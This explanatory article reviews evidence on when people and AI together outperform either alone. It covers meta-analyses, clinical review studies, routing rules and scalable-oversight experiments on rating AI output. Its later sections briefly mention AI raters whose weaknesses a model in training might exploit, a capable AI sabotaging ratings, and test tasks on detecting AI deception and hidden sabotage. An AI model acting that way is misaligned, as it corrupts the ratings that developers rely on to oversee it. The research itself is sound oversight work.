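The average also depends on which experiments researchers choose to run. The AI was the better performer in about two-thirds of the effects in the 2024 meta-analysis. Weighting the average effect for those (−0.54) and for the rest (0.46) by their shares gives −0.21, close to the reported −0.23. The same calculation would give −0.04 if the effects were split evenly, and 0.21 if the human were better in three-quarters of them. It ignores the weights that the model gives to each study, but it shows that the overall sign partly reflects the mix of tasks. The average for an organisation's own situation is therefore more relevant to it than −0.23. That is −0.54 if its AI outperforms its specialists, and 0.46 if the specialists outperform the AI.

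Reviewer 3 raised a similar concern before the 2024 paper was published. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the file of reviews and replies for the paper, the reviewer argued that researchers tend to study tasks where AI does well, so combinations will rarely beat the better of the two as the technology improves. The reviewer's main objection was that average performance hardly reflects the rare, serious errors that lead organisations to keep people involved.

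Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. One error does 500 units of harm and the others do one unit each, for a total of 549. A reviewer who prevents the most harmful error but introduces 20 one-unit errors cuts the total to 69. This would count as a failure in a meta-analysis of accuracy, because accuracy falls from 95.0% to 93.1%.

Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point, and their paper recommends measures that give more weight to more serious errors. But the objection shows only that reviewers could be valuable in this way. To prevent a serious error, they have to notice it among hundreds of sound decisions, and people are more likely to miss errors that are rare (the low-prevalence effect). An experiment with a few dozen cases per person will rarely include such an error, so these meta-analyses can't show whether reviewers would catch it.

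Pooling different measures can also hide why a combination did poorly. Both analyses count speed as performance. A person who works through an AI's output will almost always take longer than the AI alone, so any synergy effect based on time is likely to be negative, regardless of the quality of the work. The 2024 analysis also required scores for the person alone and the AI alone, so it left out tasks that neither can do without the other.

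### Is the baseline too high?

The synergy comparison may be slightly biased against the combination. Researchers measure the human's and the AI's performance with some error and use the higher score as the baseline, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance.

Suppose a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 75%, and each measured score has an independent standard error s of 3 points. The higher of the two scores will exceed 75% by s ÷ √π on average, or about 1.7 points. A combination that is also 75% accurate will therefore appear, on average, 1.7 points worse than the better of the two. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, this produces a g of about −0.11 even though the true difference is zero, and that is almost half of the reported −0.23.

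Vaccaro and colleagues don't describe a correction for this in the 2024 paper or its supplement, and Nature Human Behaviour's reviewers don't mention it. The update chooses its baseline the same way and doesn't describe a correction either.

But the example is close to the worst case, because it assumes that the person and the AI are equally good. If one is truly 5 points better, luck rarely changes which score is higher, and the average bias falls to about 0.25 points. With a true difference of 10 points, it is about 0.01 points. The bias is also smaller, about 1.2 points for equal performers, if only the human score is noisy, as when researchers know exactly how the AI did on the items they used.

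Most of the pooled experiments seem to have had large gaps between human and AI performance. Where the AI was better, the combination beat the human by 0.74 standard deviations and trailed the AI by 0.54, so the AI led the human by roughly 1.3, or about 19 points in this example. The gap was larger where the human was better. The bias probably accounts for only a small part of the overall result, and it can't explain the −0.54. But the bias could easily mislead a reader of a single study in which the two scores are close.

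The number of test items is another source of error. Some studies in the 2024 analysis estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from as few as 15 items. If an AI is right 75% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 2 percentage points with 500 items and 11 with 15. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their weights account for variation between participants but not for this kind of error, so a study with very few items can count for more than it should.

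### What were people doing in these experiments?

People had the final say in almost all the systems in the 2024 analysis. According to Berger and colleagues' coding, the AI proposed one specific answer for 283 of the 370 effects and several for 85. People saw the AI's input while they were making up their minds for 236 effects, and decided on their own first for 114. All 370 effects came from artificial settings, in a laboratory or online, rather than from routine work.

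For just two of the pooled effects, the AI's answer stood unless the person vetoed it. Many organisations have staff oversee automated decisions this way. A veto lets people accept the AI's answer by doing nothing, which they can't do when they have to enter an answer themselves. The pooled results therefore provide very little evidence about oversight by veto.

The meta-analyses also provide little evidence about verification. Participants in the underlying studies predicted whether defendants would reoffend, judged whether beer reviews were positive, looked for weapons in X-rays of baggage and guessed the winners of basketball games. They could reconsider a case, but there was usually no document that would settle whether the AI was right. For example, when the AI labels a hotel review as fake, the participant has only the review, the AI's answer and perhaps an explanation.

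Neither meta-analysis gives separate results for experiments in which people could check the AI against an independent source. Their negative averages are therefore a good reason not to expect a person's opinion to improve on a stronger AI, but they are weak evidence about what the same person could add by looking things up.

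## When can a human reviewer improve on a stronger AI?

How much a reviewer can add depends partly on how often the AI is already right. Simple algebra shows why a check that improves a mediocre AI's results can make an excellent AI's results worse.

### The accuracy of a reviewed AI

Let a be the share of outputs that the AI gets right on its own. The reviewer catches and corrects a share c of the wrong outputs, and spoils a share f of the right ones by replacing them with something wrong. The accuracy after review is then

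a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the right outputs that are still right after review, and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects. The table shows the result for a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors.

| AI alone (a) | Right outputs spoiled (f) | Per 1,000 outputs | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 40 repaired, 18 spoiled | 92.2% |
| 99% | 2% | 4 repaired, 20 spoiled | 97.4% |
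| 99% | 0.2% | 4 repaired, 2 spoiled | 99.2% |

The reviewer works equally well in the first two rows. But the better AI makes only 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, so the reviewer has few errors to catch and 990 right answers that could be wrongly rejected, and reviewing does more harm than good. To improve on the better AI, this reviewer has to make far fewer false rejections.

Review raises accuracy only if it repairs more outputs than it spoils, which means that (1 − a)c must exceed af. Rearranged, the condition is

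c/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. It is 9 when the AI is 90% accurate, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong outputs (c) and spoils 2% of the right ones (f) has a ratio of 20, so they improve on any AI less than about 95% accurate. At 99%, even a reviewer who corrects every error lowers accuracy if they spoil more than about 1% of the right outputs.

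The ratio c/f also measures how strong a reviewer's evidence is. Suppose 40% of wrong figures and 10% of right ones look too high to a colleague, a ratio of 4. If the AI gets 99% of figures right, then out of 1,000 figures, 4 wrong ones and 99 right ones will look too high. If the colleague changed figures on that impression alone, 96% of the changes would be mistakes. The impression is still a good reason to open the annual report. After checking the report, the colleague will rarely object to a right figure unless they misread the page or the report itself is wrong, so f can fall to a fraction of a percent. General review will seldom produce a ratio of 100, but looking up a clearly defined fact can.

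If an escaped error does w times as much harm as a spoiled answer, review reduces total harm when c/f exceeds a/(1 − a) divided by w. With w = 10 and a 99% accurate AI, the required ratio falls from 99 to 9.9. The reviewer with a ratio of 20 would then reduce total harm, even though they lower accuracy. Choosing w takes judgement, and an organisation should choose it before looking at the results.

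### Catching an error is not yet correcting it

The share c equals the catch rate multiplied by the share of caught errors that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and corrects half of those has a c of 40%. Catching an error without correcting it can still be useful if the organisation can withhold the output.

Similarly, rejecting a right answer lowers accuracy only if a wrong one replaces it. This affects the comparison between two methods in Irons and colleagues' experiment. People given retrieved passages caught about twice as many errors as people given an AI's explanation, but also rejected far more right answers. If the AI is 95% accurate and every rejection turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy falls to 84% with the passages and stays at about 95% with the explanations.

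Now suppose a second person rechecks each rejected answer, fixes all the real errors and restores nine in ten of the wrongly rejected answers. Accuracy becomes 97.5% with the passages and 96.8% with the explanations. The passages are now better because they catch more errors, but the second person has to recheck about 19 answers in every 100, compared with 4 with the explanations.

### Seven clinical studies

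Campagner and colleagues published counts for their seven clinical studies, in which clinicians answered first and could then revise their answers. These counts are enough to calculate c and f for each study.

| Study | AI alone | c | f | c/f | Ratio needed | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
| ECG | 70% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
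| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 83% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 81% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 73% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |

The AI was equally accurate in the knee MRI and colitis studies, but only the clinicians in the colitis study improved on it. The radiologists in the MRI study caught slightly more of the AI's errors than those clinicians did, but they also changed twice as many of its right answers to wrong ones and ended up less accurate than the AI.

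In the three studies where the final decisions beat the AI, the clinicians were already slightly better than the AI alone, so none of the seven studies shows people improving on a stronger AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can lead people to correct fewer of its errors. But by their counts, clinicians in the four studies where the AI was better lost many more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Those who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time, while those who had been wrong when the AI was right kept theirs in 59% to 84% of cases.

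The paper proves a rule for choices between two answers. It assumes that the AI alone is better than people alone, and that people keep any answer on which they and the AI agree. The combination then beats the AI alone if and only if people are right more than half the time when they overrule it. They were right in 39% to 49% of those cases in the four unsuccessful studies, and in 59% to 83% in the other three.

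The rule makes few assumptions about how people think, but it nearly restates the definition of synergy. An organisation can use it to audit past decisions but not to predict whether a new reviewer will satisfy it. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

### When the person and the AI answer separately

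In routing, the organisation chooses between separate answers from the person and the AI, so nobody has to revise the AI's answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities for this situation. The opportunity is the share of items on which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share on which the person is wrong and the AI is right.

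A perfect selector would choose the right answer whenever the person or the AI had it. Its accuracy would equal the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, and the person's accuracy plus the risk. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 questions right and the person gets 80. The table shows the results if their errors are unrelated, and if both tend to miss the same questions.

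| Per 100 questions | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 77 |
| Only the person right (opportunity) | 8 | 3 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 18 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 7 |
| Score of a perfect selector | 98 | 93 |
| Share of disagreements a selector must get right to beat the AI | over 69% | over 81% |

If h is the person's accuracy, the general formulas are

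opportunity = h(1 − a) − C and risk = a(1 − h) − C.

C is the share of items on which the human and the AI are both wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. It is zero in the middle column and 5 percentage points in the last. Overlapping errors lower the best possible score. They also make it harder to beat the AI, because there are fewer disagreements and the AI is right in a larger share of them.

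A real selector has to work without knowing the right answers. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagreed would score 85 on average in either column, five fewer than the AI alone. To gain anything, the selector needs some sign of who is right in a particular case. (In their own tests, Shi and colleagues found plenty of opportunity but had little success in using it.)

### Knowing whom to trust

Confidence is one sign of whether to follow the person or the AI. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model that combines classifications by people and machines and accounts for differences in how they express confidence. This kind of model can follow a person who is usually weaker but has good reason to be sure about a particular image.

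This works only if answers given with more confidence are more likely to be right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* makes calibration a condition for complementarity. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If a person is equally sure of everything, the selector can't use their confidence to tell which of their answers are more likely to be right.

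Overall accuracy is not enough to decide whether to trust the person or the AI. Campagner and colleagues report that Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved in 2025 that a rule using only the overall accuracies of the person and the AI can't in general achieve synergy, meaning that the pair outperforms the better of the two. If all anyone knows is that the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, it makes sense to take the AI's answer every time.

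Another approach is to look for types of cases on which the person is better. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that synergy is impossible under certain conditions and constructed examples in which it is achievable. Suppose half the claims in a set of reports are financial and half are legal. The AI gets 4% of the financial claims and 20% of the legal ones wrong, and the colleague does the reverse, so each gets 12% wrong overall. Giving more weight to the AI's answers on financial claims and to the colleague's on legal ones might reduce the error rate to 8% on each type, which would beat both. If the AI were better on both types, the colleague could not help.

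The last step depends on the assumption, in Donahue and colleagues' model, that the combination's error rate on each type of case lies between the person's and the AI's. This excludes a reviewer who is worse than the AI on legal claims in general but can tell which of its legal claims are wrong. The result is therefore good evidence against always giving one partner the same weight, but it doesn't rule out gains from a reviewer who checks individual claims against the law.

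As Ferrario and colleagues summarise it, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) trace useful differences between people and AI to two sources, different information and different capabilities. A colleague who visited the plant may know about the strike, and an AI can compare hundreds of pages of accounts without getting tired. Ferrario and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain how people should compare and reconcile what each partner contributes. For example, a colleague who knows about the strike may still not notice that the draft left it out.

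### How far do the newer bounds reach?

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim to prove that no rule for combining two partners' answers and confidence scores can beat the better partner once the correlation between the partners' errors reaches an exact threshold. For two equally accurate partners, they put this threshold at about the accuracy they share, so two partners who are each 80% accurate would need a correlation below about 0.8.

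There are good reasons not to use this number. Guo and colleagues derive the approximation for partners who do little better than chance, but illustrate it with accuracies of 75% and 80%. When both partners have accuracy a, their longer formula becomes a² ÷ (1 − a). That gives 0.5 when a is 50% but 3.2 when a is 80%, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. They also write that nearly perfect partners need a correlation close to zero, which contradicts a threshold of about a, since that would rise with accuracy. They leave the full derivations to an extended version of the paper.

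When a human and an AI are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. Any method of choosing between their answers that does better than a coin toss on those cases will be more accurate than either alone, so a hard limit at their individual accuracy would be surprising.

The paper's data support a weaker claim, that overlapping errors seem to reduce the gains from pairing a person with an AI model. Among 4,000 such pairs on an image task, the 2,153 with an error correlation below the calculated threshold gained 4.2% on average. The others gained 0.3%, which was not significantly different from zero. But an organisation shouldn't decide whether to employ reviewers by comparing a measured correlation with this threshold.

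*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also derives conditions on how human and AI errors must correlate, and tests them on forecasts of real events. Current models did not naturally meet the conditions. Prompts designed to make a model's errors run opposite to people's had limited effect, and the paper suggests that developers may have to intervene during training.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who misuses AI advice because they neglect how far it overlaps with what they already know. For example, if the person and the AI have both read the same press release, the person may count it as two pieces of evidence. In the model, the two together beat either one alone only when the AI's ability is within a certain range. When the overlap is large, a weak AI makes the person's judgments worse, because the harm from double-counting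 outweighs the little that the AI adds. A very strong AI does better without the person. This range narrows as the overlap grows. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps, but a strong enough AI is still better alone.

That upper limit holds only if the person keeps misusing the advice. Someone who weighed the advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always accept its answer. The model therefore describes one kind of mistake rather than a limit on all human review.

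In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proves that people who always choose either their own answer or the AI's can never achieve complementarity, however well they choose. But he compares the combination with the best available answer on each case, not with whichever of the two does better overall. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, someone who always chooses the better answer scores 98, against the AI's 90. That is a gain of eight by the usual definition but no gain by Ferrario's, because every answer chosen was already available.

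Ferrario considers both benchmarks legitimate, and recommends his where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. His benchmark is useful for measuring how much accuracy a selector has lost. However, no organisation can use the best answer in every case, because it would have to know which answer that was. The AI's overall accuracy is the right comparison for deciding whether to review its output or use it unchanged.

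Combining two numerical estimates can give a result better than either one, which selecting between them can't do. If an AI estimates that a plant employs 900 people, a colleague estimates 820 and the true number is 860, the average is exactly right because the two errors are equal and in opposite directions. If they had estimated 900 and 920, both would have been too high, and no average of the two, weighted or not, would have been closer to the truth than 900.

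### Pooling answers and revising an answer

The results about error correlation mostly concern statistical pooling, in which a rule combines separate answers. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude discussions in which the partners produce new answers. A reviewer who reads the AI's draft is in a different position, because the draft can change what they think and therefore which errors they make.

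Shi and colleagues measure the person's accuracy separately on items the AI got right and items it got wrong. Suppose a person working alone is 80% accurate on both kinds, and the AI is 90% accurate overall. Suppose also that seeing the AI's answers first raises the person's accuracy to 95% where the AI is right and lowers it to 40% where the AI is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%, but in every 100 items they now correct only 4 of the AI's 10 errors, whereas their independent answers would have been right on 8.

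The review formula gives the same result. With c = 40% and f = 5%, the ratio c/f is 8, just below the 9 required when the AI is 90% accurate. A selector using this person's assisted answers could reach at most 94% accuracy, compared with 98% using their independent answers.

Keeping people and AI apart is not always better. Independent answers are more useful only if there is a way to pick out the right ones, and a person who reads the AI's draft may also learn where to look, such as a page of a report that the draft cites. An organisation can keep some of both advantages by recording the person's own answer before showing them the AI's, then settling disagreements with evidence from outside both answers.

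### Does synergy show that an output deserves trust?

All these conditions concern accuracy over many cases, but a client holding one report wants to know whether to believe it. Ferrario and colleagues argue that synergy is poorly suited to that question. In its usual form, synergy is a yes-or-no property of a past set of cases, and it doesn't show whether the result will hold after the AI is updated or whether an average gain hides losses for one group of patients.

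Their alternative comes from computational reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of science. According to this theory, someone is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results in the kind of case at hand. Ferrario and colleagues treat the person, the AI and the procedure that connects them as one such process. Past synergy is then one piece of evidence that the process is reliable. They add two other kinds:

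- Whether the process fits the standards of the field. For example, the AI should predict the thing that doctors care about and not a poor substitute for it, and somebody should have tested the process under the conditions in which people will use it.
- Whether institutions keep it reliable. This includes training reviewers, recording when they overrule the AI, and telling them when an update changes its behaviour.

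They don't require synergy. If an AI never made a mistake, no combination of person and AI could beat it, yet a patient would have excellent reason to accept the answer of a doctor who always followed it. Synergy isn't sufficient either, since two poor performers can do better together than either does alone.

The criticism is right about what synergy leaves out, but two of its objections are less serious than they seem. Researchers can report the size of the gain instead of a yes or no, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge. A record of past cases can also guide a present decision. If a pharmacist has been right in 90% of the cases where they overruled an AI's dose, that is a reason to listen the next time they overrule one.

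The proposed alternative is harder to apply than the measure it would replace. Ferrario and colleagues say that reliability comes in degrees and that the weight of each kind of evidence depends on the context, so two regulators could disagree about whether the same hospital's process is reliable enough. Even a very reliable process sometimes produces a wrong answer, so a client who doubts that the plant employs 1,240 people would learn more from its staff register than from the reviewer's record.

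## Can people and AI together judge AI output better than either alone?

AI developers have to judge far more AI output than a hospital or a consultancy does. To train a chatbot, a developer usually pays people to rate or compare its answers, then adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Raters who approve fluent falsehoods therefore push the model towards producing more of them. Developers also need ratings to check whether a new model is better than the old one, and to watch for harmful behaviour in models already in use.

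Rating also gets harder as models write longer and more complex answers. Developers increasingly use AI systems as raters, so it is less clear what people contribute. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives several reasons for keeping people involved. An AI rater may have weaknesses that a model in training can exploit, and a capable enough AI might sabotage the ratings. People's values also change, and an AI can't work out what they want in a completely new situation without asking them.

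These are reasons to want human raters, but they don't show that human raters make the ratings more accurate. Several experiments have tested that directly. They come from scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, which studies how AI can help people supervise AI.

### Early attempts

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and suggests a simple explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's first answer to the rest. This can produce synergy without any skill at spotting errors, but only while people know things that the model doesn't. (People may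 also have talked for longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.)

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is an AI model that looks for bugs in AI-written code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on subjects most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants guessed first, then questioned the AI and could revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the AI's 75%.

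Participants finished with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's own answer was wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they finished with a wrong answer in about 18% of the cases where the AI was right. The ratio of these two rates, c/f, was therefore about 2, and it must be above 3 for a reviewer to improve on an AI that is 75% accurate.

Even the 38% overstates how well participants caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Contradictions would be harder to find in a more consistent AI.

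Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but the arguments had no significant overall benefit.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment had no outside sources. For the second, the researchers hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 similar questions over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

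The freelancers with the list scored 73% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. This happened even among freelancers who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that people became more confident in GPT-4's answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, an answer about surgery might state three correct anatomical facts but draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who looks up the facts will confirm each one without testing the conclusion.

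Rising confidence in a wrong answer doesn't prove bias, because web pages about the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be misleading. The results of ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer give a hint about bias. They also scored 73% on average, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers. However, the researchers did not assign this group at random, and two others in it scored 50% and 58%.

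The result is still a warning for anyone who relies on reviewers to look things up. The freelancers had independent evidence, plenty of time and good pay, but they had to decide for themselves which claims mattered and what counted as an error.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues used routing instead of having people check every answer. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. High-quality human raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated those labels as correct.

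They also built an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict as the AI's answer. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also had 475 crowdworkers, who could search the web but had no AI help, rate the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

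| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Routing combines the AI's 1,513 correct verdicts in the first row with the people's 200 in the second. The total is 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone.

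This worked because the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points between the confident and doubtful sentences, while people's fell by only 11. Having people rate the confident sentences too would have lost 167 correct verdicts.

The gain was small for the effort. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and crowdworkers made about 25 ratings an hour, so rating the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours. That would produce about 30 more correct labels, or one for every two hours of work. This may be worthwhile for labels that a developer will use many times.

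The gain may also be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. However, a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI rater was less accurate than people. Parts of its output could still have been useful to them, so Jain and colleagues tested which parts to show. They compared one unassisted group of raters with nine groups that each saw a different version of the output. Each group had about 70 people.

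Only the version that showed the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence were right 64.0% of the time and unassisted raters 61.5%, not a significant difference.

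Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were correct up to 86% of the time when the AI was correct. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and overall they did not improve significantly. Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with only a confidence score, even though the score was fairly accurate and the AI was unsure about all 280 sentences.

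Showing raters a set of arguments for each verdict neither significantly helped nor harmed them. This version had twice as much text as the next longest, and Jain and colleagues think many raters may have ignored it.

Evidence can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may find the right page but misread it. Suppose it quotes a museum's website correctly but confuses the year the museum opened with the year its founder was born. A rater who sees only the quotation can still reach the right answer. If the rater also sees the AI's reasoning and verdict, they may make the same mistake.

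### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues then repeated the evidence-only version with 264 raters, to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Together with the AI's confident verdicts on the other sentences, this gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice rather than evidence. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, whereas the repeat was open to people who had already taken part. In a later round, unassisted individual raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Routing doubtful sentences to these more practised raters gave 90.3%, so practice could account for about half of the apparent benefit of evidence. It could account for more, because the later round had fewer ratings per sentence and majority votes tend to improve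 with more ratings.

Routing still helped after the raters had practised, but showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate on the doubtful sentences. This is plausible, because the more often raters are right on their own, the more often following the AI can lead them to a wrong answer.

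### The same methods on other tasks

Rishub Jain then led two studies that tried similar methods on other tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 questions from nine sources to test factual knowledge, expert science, reading long texts and detecting deception by AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and more than 420 crowdworkers also answered. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the AI was already right on 98.3% of its questions.

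On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, about four more right answers than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size would detect such a small gain only about 5% of the time, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have beaten the AI alone by no more than 8.9 percentage points. The routing rules achieved so little of that gain because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was essentially unrelated to whether its answer was right.

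Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions the AI got wrong was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. That is possible, but accuracy didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong, so the two suggestions may have contained little that was useful for answering them. Xu and colleagues also noticed that participants tended to stay with the first suggestion even when the second was right.

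In the other method, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average. It answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results. The method raised human accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that need a web search, but lowered it by 42 on expert science questions. All these figures come from small subsets.

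It gained nothing on deception. When the question was whether a chatbot was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the AI divided it into smaller questions about the gardening advice and none about the chatbot's behaviour.

### A larger opportunity

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where AI made more errors for people to correct. From more than forty existing tests, they kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. This excluded some tests of whether AI can detect hidden sabotage, because models already scored about 96% on them. The results therefore apply to tasks that are hard for models and can't show how much people would help in rating ordinary output.

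The final set had 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some asked for facts or asked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Others asked whether an AI was lying or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and usually took the most common answer among three raters.

People without assistance were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would therefore score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

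Adding people could also improve on a single model's accuracy more than adding a second model. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview than with people's. A perfect selector choosing between the two models would score 74.9% on the test items, while one choosing between people and either model would score 78% to 79%, even though people were slightly less accurate than either model. On clearly specified household tasks, for example, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted.

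### Assistance made people's errors more like the AI's

In one form of assistance, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. The researchers tried to limit overreliance by putting the candidates in random order and hiding Sonnet's confidence.

With assistance, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the roughly 1,373 items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They corrected about 283 of these errors with assistance, compared with 504 without it. Assistance added about 189 right answers on the items that Sonnet got right, but those needed no correction. As a result, a perfect selector would have scored only 72.4% with the assisted answers.

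In the other form of assistance, Gemini divided each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Human accuracy rose to 64.5% overall, but on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People mostly reviewed Gemini's answers instead of supplying missing ones. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

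One item shows how a sensible argument can mislead raters. A user asked a chatbot whether music can have bad effects, and raters had to choose between two replies that made the same four points. One reply ended by asking whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters.

Sonnet favoured the other reply and argued that the question about the movie seemed out of place. All three raters who saw this argument agreed with Sonnet, as did all three who received Gemini's help. The item didn't include the earlier conversation, in which the user had presumably mentioned a movie, so nobody could check whether the argument was sound.

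These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. The models searched the web for the factual questions when they answered alone, but couldn't when they assisted people. This may explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points when people saw Sonnet's candidates.

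Small choices in the analysis can also create an apparent effect. An early version of the analysis discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers to the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format. This error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions, and the researchers later corrected it.

### Routing that rarely found the right person

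Shi and colleagues then tested whether routing could use the large opportunity they had found. They compared simple rules, such as taking the answer given with more confidence, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

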